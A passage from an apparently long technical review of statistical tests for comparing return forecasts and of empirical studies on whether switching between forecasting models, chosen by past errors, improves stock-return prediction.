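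$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat c_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j\,\hat c_j$$

where $\hat c_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, $\hat c_j$ is the covariance between values $j$ months apart, and the weights $w_j$ usually decline with $j$. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, the statistic is close to standard normal in a long evaluation period. A value above 1.645 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the rule is better.

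The covariances matter most when forecasts overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of returns, so their errors are correlated and contain less information than two independent errors would. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance for such forecasts is often negative in small samples, which makes the test statistic meaningless. Suitable declining weights on the covariances prevent negative estimates.

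The test has little power against gains of a realistic size. A model with a true R² of 1% beats a forecast of the known mean by about 0.05 standard deviations a month. Over the 396 months of Timmermann's evaluation period, the expected statistic is about 1.0, and the test detects the gain 26% of the time. With a true R² of 0.5%, it detects the gain 17% of the time. A statistic below 1.645 is therefore weak evidence that switching is useless.

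When the rule picks the prevailing mean, its forecast equals the benchmark's and $d_t$ is zero. If that happens in 300 of 396 months, only the other 96 distinguish the rule from the benchmark. The variance of $d_t$ also rises sharply when the rule switches from a candidate with stable forecasts to one with volatile forecasts. It helps to report how often the rule used each candidate and to recompute the statistic without the one or two most influential months.

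### When the model contains the benchmark

The benchmark, a constant-mean forecast, is a predictive regression with the coefficient on the predictor set to zero. If the predictor is useless, the regression's forecasts converge on the benchmark's as the estimates improve. The usual argument that the test statistic is normally distributed then fails, because the average loss difference and its variance both shrink toward zero.

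Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, derive what happens with one useless predictor, an expanding estimation window and noise of constant variance. Suppose the forecasts begin after a fraction $\rho$ of the sample. In long samples, the sum of the loss differences, divided by the error variance, behaves like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2) + \ln\rho$$

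where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The average is $\ln\rho$, or −0.69 if the forecasts begin halfway through. The larger model is therefore expected to lose, even though the hypothesis under test is that its extra coefficient is truly zero.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this expected loss. With $\bar r_t$ for the benchmark's forecast and $\hat r_t$ for the larger model's, they compute

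$$g_t = (r_t-\bar r_t)^2 - \left[(r_t-\hat r_t)^2 - (\bar r_t-\hat r_t)^2\right]$$

and test whether the average of $g_t$ is above zero. For forecasts one period ahead, an ordinary t-statistic will do, with critical values of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. They ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A 10% test on the unadjusted difference rejected less than 1% of the time in the median set. With the adjustment, the figure was about 8%.

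Multiplying out the squares gives $g_t = 2(r_t-\bar r_t)(\hat r_t-\bar r_t)$. The test thus measures whether returns tend to be above the benchmark forecast when the model's forecast is above it, not whether the model has a lower MSE. For a predictor with a true R² of 0.5% and a coefficient estimated on 120 months, estimation noise adds about 0.83% of the return variance to the squared error, so the regression is expected to do worse than the known mean by 0.33% of the variance. Yet the expected average of $g_t$ is positive, at 1% of the variance. With enough data, the test would reject in favor of a model that forecasts worse than the benchmark. A study that reports a significant Clark–West statistic should therefore also report the plain out-of-sample R².

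Clark and West studied regressions with a fixed number of extra coefficients, which does not describe a switching rule. Their adjustment still makes sense here, because if returns are unpredictable and the benchmark is close to the true mean, $g_t$ averages about zero for any forecast made from past data. The critical values are less certain. Two candidates can also share some predictors without either containing the other. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) proposes a modified Diebold–Mariano test for that case.

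### Testing a whole forecasting method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare whole forecasting methods, including the estimation window. Under their approach, a small model that is wrong but easy to estimate can rightly beat a correct larger model whose estimates are noisy. This suits forecasters because estimation noise affects their forecasts.

Giacomini and White's test of predictive ability requires each forecast to depend on a limited stretch of past data. A switching rule meets this condition if both its estimation window and its selection window roll. With a 120-month estimation window and a 36-month selection window, the oldest error used for selection comes from coefficients fitted to the preceding 120 months, so each forecast depends on about 156 months of data. The test can then treat the whole rule as one forecasting method. An expanding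 window violates the condition, as does the usual benchmark, the prevailing mean, which averages all past returns. A researcher who wants to use the test as designed has to replace the prevailing mean with a rolling average.

Giacomini and White test whether anything known today helps predict which method will have the smaller error next time. The researcher chooses a short list $h_t$ of variables known at time $t$, usually including a constant, and multiplies each by the next loss difference to get $z_{t+1} = h_t d_{t+1}$. The statistic for forecasts one period ahead is

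$$n\,\bar z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar z, \qquad \hat\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_{t+1}z_{t+1}'$$

and its reference distribution is chi-squared with one degree of freedom per variable. With a constant and one other variable, the 5% critical value is 5.99.

This allows a direct test of the premise behind switching. For two candidates, each kept throughout, $h_t$ can contain a constant and the current gap between their trailing MSEs. If that gap doesn't predict the next loss difference, there is no reason to choose by it. Giacomini and White suggest regressing past loss differences on $h_t$ and using the fitted relation to choose the next forecast. A switching rule works similarly, except that the relation is assumed instead of estimated. Variables other than past errors can also be used in $h_t$. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) compares several methods within particular economic conditions,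 such as an oil price shock or a financial crisis.

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that two different forecasts have the same expected squared error, given everything known today, only if the expected return lies exactly halfway between them. If the forecasts are 0.4% and 0.8%, the expected return must be 0.6%. If refitting moves them to 0.5% and 1.1% next month, it must become 0.8%. The market's expected return would have to follow the forecaster's estimation errors, which is absurd. The hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy is therefore false almost by construction, and failing to reject it shows only that the test did not detect the difference with the chosen variables and available data.

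Researchers also use the Giacomini–White statistic with only a constant in $h_t$ to test whether two methods are equally accurate on average. Zhu and Timmermann show that this test can also be unreliable, because rolling estimates make the loss differences correlated over time and the formula doesn't account for that correlation. In one simulation, they compared a 30-observation rolling average with a forecast of zero, using strongly skewed data for which both were equally accurate on average. With 200 forecasts, the test rejected equal accuracy 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for the correlation, rejected it 11% of the time.

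A test that divides the evaluation period into blocks rejected 5% of the time, as it should. It averages the loss differences within each of $K$ blocks and applies an ordinary t-test to those averages. It requires no covariance estimates, which is useful for a rule whose loss differences behave irregularly. Zhu and Timmermann used two blocks, and a two-sided 5% test then needs a t-statistic of 12.7, so it will miss many real gains. Using more blocks lowers the required t-statistic, but the blocks must be long enough for their averages to be nearly independent. The test also assumes that the loss differences behave the same way throughout, which is doubtful if markets change.

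### When a researcher tried many rules

None of these tests allows for a search. If a researcher tries sixty versions of a switching rule and tests only the best, the critical value of 1.645 is far too low, for the same reason that the best of twenty worthless models looks skilled. Data snooping is the usual name for this reuse of data, and White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that allows for it. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average loss difference between the benchmark and version $k$. The statistic is the largest one, scaled by the length of the evaluation period:

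$$V = \max_k \sqrt n\,\bar d_k$$

The hypothesis is that even the best version is no better than the benchmark. To see how large $V$ would be by luck, the researcher builds artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random from the real one. She keeps each month's loss differences for all versions together, which preserves the correlations between versions. In each artificial history she computes $V^* = \max_k \sqrt n(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$, where subtracting $\bar d_k$ removes any real advantage or disadvantage. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $V^*$ exceeds $V$.

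The Reality Check treats every version as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding poor versions to the list makes a good one harder to detect. Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, reduces this problem. It divides each $\bar d_k$ by its standard error, so that an erratic version can't dominate the maximum. It also no longer treats a version as equal to the benchmark if that version's t-statistic is below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which is −1.89 for 396 months.

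The list should contain the versions of the whole rule, each with the forecasts it would have issued. The candidates inside a rule need no such correction, because if the rule picks lucky candidates, its later forecasts will be worse, and the evaluation period already includes those forecasts. Cooper and Gulen point out that the Reality Check compares fixed models, so it doesn't directly apply to a procedure whose model may change every month. That is a sound objection to running the test on the candidates, but a switching rule with fixed settings produces one series of forecasts and can enter the list like any other method. Cooper and Gulen also suggest making the check part of the rule, which would then use a winning model only after that model had passed the check in a separate confirmation period.

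The p-value is valid only if the list includes everything the researcher tried.

### Settings chosen after the fact

Judging a switching rule only by the forecasts it makes after each monthly choice avoids the bias from picking models that did well in the past. The results can still be biased if the researcher chose the candidate list, selection window or start date because it gave good results.

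The start date is easy to overlook because every study needs one. Hansen and Timmermann considered a regression that adds only useless predictors to a smaller benchmark. They calculated what happens when a researcher compares the two models using every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample, then reports the most favorable result.

| Nominal level of the test | Actual rejection rate, one extra predictor | Actual rejection rate, five extra predictors |
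|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

False discoveries are most common when the evaluation period is short. Searching only the start dates between 80% and 90% of the sample raises the rejection rate of a 5% test above 10%. A real effect is easiest to detect with an early start date, which leaves many months to evaluate. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value from the full search must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

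Hansen and Timmermann applied the correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One predictor, the default spread (the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds), often looked significant at the 5% or 10% level if the evaluation began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which the correction raised to more than 10%. The dividend yield remained significant after the correction because its smallest p-value was below 0.1%.

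Their critical values are for regressions with expanding windows and don't apply to a switching rule. A researcher can still follow their practice by plotting the rule's gain for every feasible start date and reporting how it varies across selection windows and candidate lists. She can also make the choice of selection window part of the rule, based on past results, as an investor might have done. That removes one choice made after the fact, though she still has to decide which windows to include.

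### Lower error and higher profit

An investor cares about money, and the forecast with the lower MSE doesn't always earn more. It helps to start with a case in which the two always agree. Suppose an investor's risk aversion is $\gamma$, the variance of returns is a known constant $\sigma^2$, and she puts a fraction $w_t = f_t/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ of her wealth into stocks when the forecast excess return is $f_t$. Her excess return, less a penalty for risk, is

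$$w_t r_t - \frac{\gamma}{2}w_t^2\sigma^2 = \frac{r_t^2 - (r_t-f_t)^2}{2\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Because $r_t^2$ is the same for every forecast, the one with the lowest MSE also gives her the highest average benefit.

The agreement no longer holds when any of these conditions fails. Many investors can't borrow or bet against the market, so they act the same way on a forecast of −1% as on one of −5%. Risk also changes over time, and a given forecast error loses an investor less money in a turbulent month if she has already cut her position. Trading also costs money, and the MSE doesn't measure how often a forecast makes her trade.

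Studies capture these effects with the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return and turnover. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return that the investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Measured in excess of the interest rate, it is approximately

$$CE = \bar x - \frac{\gamma}{2}s^2$$

where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the portfolio's excess return. Turnover is the average change in the fraction invested, $|w_t - w_{t-1}|$, ignoring the drift caused by price movements. Multiplying turnover by the cost per dollar traded gives the average trading cost.

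In the constructed example below, the investor holds stocks if the forecast is positive and Treasury bills otherwise. She starts out holding stocks. Figures are in per cent.

| Month | Excess return | Forecast A | Forecast B | Position with A | Position with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Stocks | Stocks |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | Stocks | Bills |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | Stocks | Stocks |
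| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | Stocks | Bills |

Forecast B always gets the sign of the return right but overstates its size. The next table compares the two forecasts, assuming a risk aversion of three. The last three rows also include a cost of 0.4% per trade.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2.63 | 3.13 |
| Average excess return | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Certainty-equivalent return | 0.96% | 1.22% |
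| Monthly turnover | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average excess return after costs | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio after costs | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Certainty-equivalent return after costs | 0.96% | 0.92% |

Forecast A has the lower MSE, but B earns more before costs because the investor acts only on the forecast's sign. After costs, the ranking depends on the measure of economic value. B still has the higher Sharpe ratio because it takes less risk, but A has the higher certainty-equivalent return because this moderately risk-averse investor prefers A's extra return to B's lower risk. A forecaster should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, so that it doesn't become another setting she can choose afterward.

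A switching rule can increase turnover, because changing models can change the forecast's sign even when the predictors have barely changed. Trailing squared error doesn't penalize this extra turnover.

### Choosing in real time

Cooper and Gulen tested how a large reported profit changes when an investor has to choose the settings as she goes. In their US monthly search, a dollar grew to between $5.58 and $84.25, depending on the combination of predictors and estimation window. They then simulated an investor who searched the same combinations each month using only past data. Each month she picked the combination that would have earned the most over its estimation window, then held the market for that month if the forecast was positive and Treasury bills otherwise.

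They repeated this with quarterly US data and with monthly data for 13 countries, where the investor also chose which country's market to hold. The table shows the final value of one dollar invested.

| Data | Buy and hold | Best version in hindsight | Chosen in real time, no costs | Chosen in real time, 0.1% per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly, 1964–1992 | $17.55 | $84.25 | $35.22 | $14.44 |
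| US quarterly, 1973–1998 | $18.99 | $40.03 | $17.08 | $16.53 |
| 13 countries, monthly, 1980–1995 | $8.70 | not reported | $8.92 | $9.54 |

Only the US monthly data gave statistically significant evidence of predictability. Without trading costs, the investor's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.09 for holding the market. A cost of 0.1% per trade cut it to 0.10 and left her with less money than buying and holding. She took the cost into account when choosing a model and buying stocks, so her choices changed with it, which is how she could end up with slightly more money with costs than without them in the international data.

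The experiment is close to a test of the switching rule, but the investor ranked models by how profitable they would have been over the same data used to fit them, rather than by out-of-sample squared error. In-sample ranking favors models with many predictors, so ranking by trailing out-of-sample squared error might have chosen better. Cooper and Gulen compared the results with buying and holding and with the best version in hindsight, but not with an equal-weighted average of the forecasts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether averaging would have kept more of the gain.

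The conclusion can depend heavily on the measure. For the US monthly data, Cooper and Gulen let the investor choose only the estimation window in real time and tried six criteria for selecting the predictors. All six versions passed three tests based on risk-adjusted returns or market timing, but none passed a test of whether higher forecasts went with higher returns.

Even the $35.22 may partly reflect hindsight. Cooper and Gulen list twelve settings that a researcher must fix, including the trading rule and the forecast horizon, and their main experiment let the investor choose at most three of them. The nine predictors in the US monthly data came from an earlier study that had already found them useful over much of the same period.

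## What studies of return prediction found

Several studies have simulated an investor who chooses a forecasting model each month or year. In most of them, the investor chooses by in-sample fit or past profit. The studies by Welch and Goyal and by Timmermann come closest to the switching rule, because their investor chooses by past squared forecast errors. The most encouraging results come from older studies that selected models by in-sample fit.

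### Choosing by in-sample fit

Later studies followed the approach of Pesaran and Timmermann (1995). Aiolfi and Favero (2005) replicated their search in *Model Uncertainty, Thick Modelling and the Predictability of Stock Returns*. The search used monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 from January 1954. The nine predictors were the dividend yield, the price–earnings ratio, two Treasury bill rates with a lag of each, inflation, and the growth of industrial output and of the money supply.

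In Pesaran and Timmermann's study, an investor fits 512 regressions every month from December 1959 to November 1992, one for each combination of predictors, using all the data so far. She picks one regression by a measure such as adjusted R² or BIC. She holds stocks if its forecast for the next month is positive and Treasury bills otherwise. Cooper and Gulen add that Pesaran and Timmermann also tried picking the regression by past success at forecasting the sign of returns, by Sharpe ratio and by accumulated wealth. In one version, the investor also chose the criterion.

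In the volatile 1970s, Pesaran and Timmermann found enough predictability for an investor to beat a buy-and-hold strategy after trading costs.

Welch and Goyal object that the study never uses the prevailing mean as a benchmark, which makes its results hard to compare with theirs. The objection matters less for profits than for forecast errors. The average excess return since 1954 almost certainly stayed positive throughout, so an investor who forecast the prevailing mean would have held stocks every month and earned the buy-and-hold profit. But the study gives no evidence that the selected models had a lower MSE than the prevailing mean.

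Beating the market also does not show that reselection helped, because fixed models can beat it too. Cooper and Gulen took Pesaran and Timmermann's nine predictors and tested all 511 combinations of one or more, keeping each combination fixed from 1964 to 1992 and refitting only its coefficients. With expanding estimation windows and no trading costs, 89% of these fixed combinations had a Jensen's alpha (the average return beyond what exposure to the market explains) that was significantly positive and higher than the buy-and-hold figure. 97% passed a test of whether their forecasts told rising months from falling ones.

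So an investor who had picked one combination at random in 1964 and never changed it would very probably have looked skilled. The predictors accounted for the good results in that period, and researchers already knew that these predictors had worked. To show that reselecting every month helped, an investor would have had to beat the typical fixed choice, not just the market.

Pesaran and Timmermann extended the method to British stocks in 2000 and again found predictability that an investor could have used to get a better trade-off between risk and return than by holding the market. In an earlier version of the study, which covers 1970 to 1992, they discuss how to design a search that can cope with rare events such as the extreme volatility of British returns in 1974 and 1975. Such events have an especially large effect on a rule based on squared errors.

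Aiolfi and Favero extended the American sample to 2001 and found that predictability weakened considerably in the 1990s. The table gives the share of months in which the forecast had the right sign, first for the regression with the highest adjusted R² each month and then for the average of all the forecasts. The last column is a Diebold–Mariano statistic, and negative values indicate that the average was more accurate.

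| Period | Best-fitting model | Average of all forecasts | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 57% | 57% | −0.98 |
| 1970–1980 | 62% | 58% | −0.88 |
| 1980–1990 | 57% | 62% | −1.16 |
| 1990–2000 | 48% | 47% | −0.22 |

The best-fitting model predicted the sign of returns significantly better than chance only in the 1970s. In the 1990s it was right less than half the time. Chance alone moves a ten-year hit rate by four or five percentage points, so most of the differences between the two middle columns are small.

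Aiolfi and Favero report that the average beat the best-fitting model at the 1% level over the full sample. That is hard to reconcile with their results by decade. Pooling the four statistics in the table gives about −1.6, and no weighting of the decades brings it below −1.8, while the 1% level requires −2.3 or lower. For both sets of results to hold, the full-sample variance would have to be estimated very differently from the decade variances. The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence looks weaker than the stated significance.

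They also observe that the selection criterion barely distinguishes models that rank near each other. An investor who picks the top model is therefore often choosing among near-ties, and the top model may change from one month to the next for no good reason.

### One choice, fourteen markets

Peter Bossaerts and Pierre Hillion ran a stricter test in *Implementing Statistical Criteria to Select Return Forecasting Models* (1999). They applied seven selection criteria, two of them based on out-of-sample errors, to 14 national stock markets. For each market they chose a model once, in May 1990, and judged it over the following 60 months. Because they never reselected, they tested only the first step of a switching rule, which is whether a good record at one date predicts performance over the next five years.

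As Aiolfi and Favero summarize the result, even the best models had no out-of-sample predictive power. Choosing models by criteria designed to prevent overfitting did not help, and neither did choosing them by past forecast errors.

One failure over 60 months is weak evidence against the useful model from the earlier calculations, which has a true R² of 1%. Over that period, its expected Diebold–Mariano statistic against the known mean is 0.39, and a 5% test detects it about 10% of the time. Using fourteen independent markets would raise that to about 42%, but national markets move together, so the real figure is probably lower. Bossaerts and Hillion argue that low power does not explain their result. They may well be right if predictability is as strong as their in-sample fits suggested, but they can't be right if the R² is 1% or less, which is all that most later researchers would hope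 for.

Welch and Goyal have a different reservation, that the failure is difficult to generalize from because the dividend yield was already known to have predicted badly in the test period, 1990 to 1995, and the 14 markets are correlated.

Cooper and Gulen ran their own search on Bossaerts and Hillion's data for 13 of the countries. Each country has ten predictors, including past stock and bond returns, interest rates, the dividend yield and an indicator for January. Combining every set of these predictors with each of three estimation windows gives 39,897 fixed versions across the countries, evaluated over periods starting in 1980 or later and ending in 1995. Depending on the test, between 1.0% and 4.9% of the versions passed at the 5% level, no more than would be expected by chance if none of them worked. For France, a fairly typical country in this data set, the best model built from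 random numbers matched or beat the best real one on every measure after 15 searches.

No selection criterion could have helped much with such a list. In Pesaran and Timmermann's data, most fixed versions passed, which suggests that the two studies' results differ mainly because only one had candidates that worked in its period.

How a researcher chooses a single model in advance also matters. Cooper and Gulen examined the practice of finding the model that best fits the full sample, then testing it "out of sample" on the same years by refitting its coefficients on past data only. On Pesaran and Timmermann's data, the best-fitting model ranked second out of 1,533 versions with an expanding window, but at the median or below with the two shorter windows. Bossaerts and Hillion had already warned that this practice creates a strong bias toward finding predictability, and they avoided it by fixing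 their models in May 1990.

### Choosing by cumulative forecast error

Welch and Goyal's model selection method, which they label "ms", switches each period to the combination of predictors with the lowest cumulative out-of-sample error, counting all past errors rather than only recent ones. The data run from 1927 to 2005. The predictors include valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and share issuance, but not the consumption–wealth ratio, and they form many thousands of combinations.

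The table shows how the selected forecasts performed against the prevailing mean. The R² values are adjusted for the number of variables, and the last column is in percentage points per year or per five years.

| Forecast horizon | Forecasts begin | Out-of-sample R² | Increase in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1947 | −22.50% | 1.69 |
| One year | 1965 | −23.71% | 1.79 |
| Five years | 1947 | −14,465.67% | 408.06 |
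| Five years | 1965 | −122.89% | 18.03 |

Welch and Goyal call the five-year result of −122.89% the worst predictive performance in their article. Nearly all of the poor performance came before 1965, probably because data were scarce. Twenty years contain only four five-year periods that don't overlap. A regression with many predictors can fit such a small sample almost perfectly and then produce absurd forecasts, and the record of past forecasts that might have exposed the problem was still very short. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform with sixty years of data, though it doesn't support the method either.

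In the annual results, the selected forecasts did well until 1976 and badly afterwards, with an R² of −43.40% over the last 30 years of the sample.

Welch and Goyal also tested 16 predictors one at a time. With forecasts starting in 1965, keeping any one of them for forty years would have produced smaller errors than reselecting a model every year by past error. The selection method raised the annual RMSE by 1.79 points over the prevailing mean, while the worst single predictor, the return on long-term government bonds, raised it by 1.18. Only the regression that used nearly all the predictors at once did worse than the selection method, with an increase of 6.19 points.

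For monthly forecasts, Welch and Goyal don't give the method's R², but it can be worked out from another of their tests. They mix the method's forecast with the prevailing mean and find the weight $\lambda$ on the method that would have minimized the MSE in hindsight. Let $q$ be the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda^2 q, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rule}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = (1-2\lambda)\,q$$

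With forecasts from 1947, the best weight was 0.09 and the mix lowered the monthly RMSE by 0.0004 points. If a typical monthly error is about 4.3 points, the MSE fell by about 0.0034, so $q$ is about 0.42. The method's own MSE therefore exceeded the prevailing mean's by about $0.82 \times 0.42$, or 0.35, an R² of about −1.9%. With forecasts from 1965, the weight was 0.14, the reduction was 0.0009 and the R² was about −1.5%. These figures are rough because the published inputs are rounded. The same steps applied to the annual data from 1947 give an RMSE increase of about 1.6 points, close to the 1.69 that Welch and Goyal report.

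The value of $q$ also suggests what went wrong. On average, the selected forecast was about 0.65 points a month away from the prevailing mean, whereas a predictor with a true R² of 0.5% would justify deviations of only about 0.3 points. The method's forecasts therefore deviated from the mean about twice as much as a good predictor could justify, even though the method had much less information than such a predictor.

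The best weight of 0.09 is above zero, so the forecasts may have contained a little information, but an investor couldn't have used it. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the weight each month from past data, the mix had an RMSE about 0.02 points higher than that of the prevailing mean.

These results are strong evidence against searching through all combinations of a long list of predictors, even with an out-of-sample criterion, but weaker evidence against the switching rule with a short list. Among thousands of combinations, some can easily do well by luck. The method also keeps counting old errors, so a model that did well up to 1976 could stay in use long after it stopped working.

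### The switching rule with nine candidates

Timmermann's "previous best" forecast is the closest match to the rule, and his study also makes the right comparisons. He used it to choose among his nine methods for three monthly return series from 1970 to 2005. The first is the return on a portfolio of US stocks weighted by market value. The second is the return on a portfolio that gives every stock the same weight, so small companies dominate it. The third, known as SMB, is the return on small companies minus the return on big ones.

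He ran everything once with expanding windows and once with ten-year rolling windows. The table gives annualized RMSEs in per cent, so 15.87 corresponds to about 4.6 percentage points a month. The last two columns convert these RMSEs into out-of-sample R² against the prevailing mean in the same row.

| Returns and window | Prevailing mean | Switching rule | Equal-weighted average | Best single method in hindsight | R², rule | R², average |
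|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted, expanding | 15.87 | 15.88 | 15.80 | 15.87 (prevailing mean) | −0.1% | 0.9% |
| Value-weighted, rolling | 15.93 | 16.02 | 15.98 | 15.93 (prevailing mean) | −1.1% | −0.6% |
| Equally weighted, expanding | 20.03 | 19.80 | 19.57 | 19.26 (two-layer neural network) | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Equally weighted, rolling | 20.18 | 20.76 | 19.88 | 20.03 (autoregression) | −5.8% | 3.0% |
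| Small minus big, expanding | 11.44 | 11.37 | 11.27 | 11.35 (autoregression) | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Small minus big, rolling | 11.53 | 12.70 | 11.92 | 11.53 (prevailing mean) | −21.3% | −6.9% |

The rule beat the prevailing mean in two of the six cases. It never beat the equal-weighted average or the best single method, though nobody could have identified the best method in 1970. A forecaster might well have chosen the autoregression in advance, since it is a standard model, and using it throughout beat the rule in five of the six cases. The exception was the value-weighted portfolio with expanding windows, where the rule had an RMSE of 15.88 and the autoregression had one of 15.92.

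The equally weighted portfolio's returns are easier to predict than the whole market's, for which an R² of 2.3% would be extraordinary. The portfolio gives small stocks as much weight as large ones, and because small stocks trade less actively, its returns are more correlated from one month to the next. An investor might find it hard to profit from this predictability, because she would have to trade those same small stocks.

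The results by decade suggest that the two successes didn't come from switching models. With expanding windows, the rule's RMSE on equally weighted returns was 18.14 in the 1980s and 15.40 in the 1990s, the same as the autoregression's. Their results also matched on a separate test of whether the forecasts got the sign of returns right. For small minus big, the rule again matched the autoregression in both decades and on both measures. On value-weighted returns, it matched the factor-augmented autoregression, which adds macroeconomic data.

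The simplest explanation is that by 1980 the rule had settled on one method for each series and then kept it, or switched only between methods with nearly identical forecasts. The record of past errors keeps growing, so after ten years a new monthly error can seldom change the ranking. In effect, the forecaster chose a method once, after a ten-year trial. During that trial, in the 1970s, the rule predicted equally weighted returns less accurately than two simpler alternatives, with an RMSE of 23.81, compared with 23.54 for the prevailing mean and 23.32 for the autoregression.

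The trial also failed to identify the best method. The two-layer neural network had the lowest RMSE on equally weighted returns over the 1970s, at 22.95, but the rule's results after that match the autoregression's. Timmermann gives the formula only for the rolling version, so the expanding record may also include errors from before 1970, which could explain this. In the 1980s the network had an RMSE of 17.58, compared with the rule's 18.14.

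The results for the value-weighted portfolio show the other side of the tradeoff in settling on one method. The table compares the rule with the prevailing mean, again using expanding windows.

| Decade | RMSE, prevailing mean | RMSE, rule | R², rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 16.91 | 17.22 | −3.7% |
| 1980s | 16.69 | 16.04 | 7.6% |
| 1990s | 13.60 | 13.71 | −1.6% |

The factor-augmented model performed very well in the 1980s, when the rule was using it, but losses before and after that decade canceled the whole gain. The rule would therefore have looked far better in an evaluation done in 1990 than in one done in 2005.

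With rolling windows, the rule forecast worse than the prevailing mean on all three series. It did worst on small minus big, with an R² of −21.3%. About three quarters of that shortfall came in 2000–2005, which is a sixth of the sample. The figures for the full period and the three earlier decades imply that the rule's RMSE in those six years was about 20.1, against 16.6 for the prevailing mean. The prevailing mean's errors show that the series was also exceptionally volatile then, so a small number of months may be responsible for the shortfall in those years.

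Timmermann tested the rolling forecasts with Giacomini and White's statistic. None of the rule's three losses to the prevailing mean is significant, with p-values of 0.560, 0.154 and 0.191. Even the loss of 21.3% could be chance by this test, which shows how little 36 years of monthly returns can establish. Against the equal-weighted average, the p-values are 0.750, 0.003 and 0.357. There is therefore good evidence that averaging beat switching on equally weighted returns. On the other two series, averaging had the lower error in this sample, but the difference is not significant. Timmermann adds that such tests assume a stability that is inconsistent with his own argument that markets change.

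He did not run these tests on the expanding-window forecasts, so both of the rule's gains lack a formal test.

### Models that nobody could pick in time

A switching rule can fail because no candidate model works or because the rule picks the wrong one. Evidence on exchange rates points to the second problem. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (2009), Lucio Sarno and Giorgio Valente let the economic variables in the forecasting model change freely over time. With hindsight, they could find models that linked exchange rates to economic fundamentals well, but they could not pick those models in advance using the usual selection criteria. They attribute this largely to frequent shifts in which variables mattered.

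A good fit in hindsight doesn't prove that the fundamentals contained usable information, because a researcher who may choose a different model for every period after seeing the outcome will find a good fit even among worthless models. In the earlier example with the known mean and one useful model, picking the closer forecast each month in hindsight gave an R² of about 7% when the true figure was 1%. The failure to select the models in advance is the firmer finding, and it matches the results for stocks.

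Results from simulations are more favorable. Gulen's *Learning about out-of-sample predictability and its impact on real-time investment decisions* models an investor who chooses her market-timing model by its past out-of-sample performance. She gradually learned to buy and hold when the simulated returns were unpredictable, but when they were predictable, she identified what predicted them and beat buying and holding. The method was most useful when trading costs were high, presumably because it kept her from acting on forecasts that had never worked.

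A good selection rule should produce both outcomes. How far they carry over to actual markets depends on how strong the predictability is in the simulation. With a true R² of 1% and many useless models to choose from, it takes decades to identify the useful one. The researcher can also build the simulation so that the useful model stays useful, which an investor in actual markets can't count on.

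### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which years each study covers, and above all from whether they include the oil shock. The S&P 500 fell from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974, then recovered to 95.19 by June 1975. Welch and Goyal found that many predictors owe their apparent success to this episode and that none performed well in the 30 years after it. Pesaran and Timmermann's best decade includes the oil shock, and Welch and Goyal's selection method did well until 1976. Bossaerts and Hillion's test period starts long after the shock.

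Welch and Goyal point out that predicting a large shock is worth something, which is a reason not to dismiss those years as a fluke. But the months all come from one event, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated months would.

Timmermann's rule did worse than the prevailing mean on value-weighted returns in the 1970s, even though one of its candidates, the factor-augmented model, had a positive R² over 36-month windows in 1974–76. The rule's RMSE for the decade was 17.22, compared with 16.90 for that model. This does not necessarily contradict the account above, because the rule had only a few years of errors to go on, and a record that starts in 1970 may be too short to rank the models reliably by 1974.

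The measure of success matters too. Pesaran and Timmermann judged their investor by profit, while Welch and Goyal judged theirs mainly by squared error. Timmermann reports RMSEs and a one-sided test of whether forecasts get the sign of returns right, in which values above 1.645 are significant at the 5% level.

| Returns | Prevailing mean | Switching rule | Equal-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
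| Value-weighted | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.45 |
| Equally weighted | 0.81 | 3.11 | 2.29 |
| Small minus big | −1.39 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

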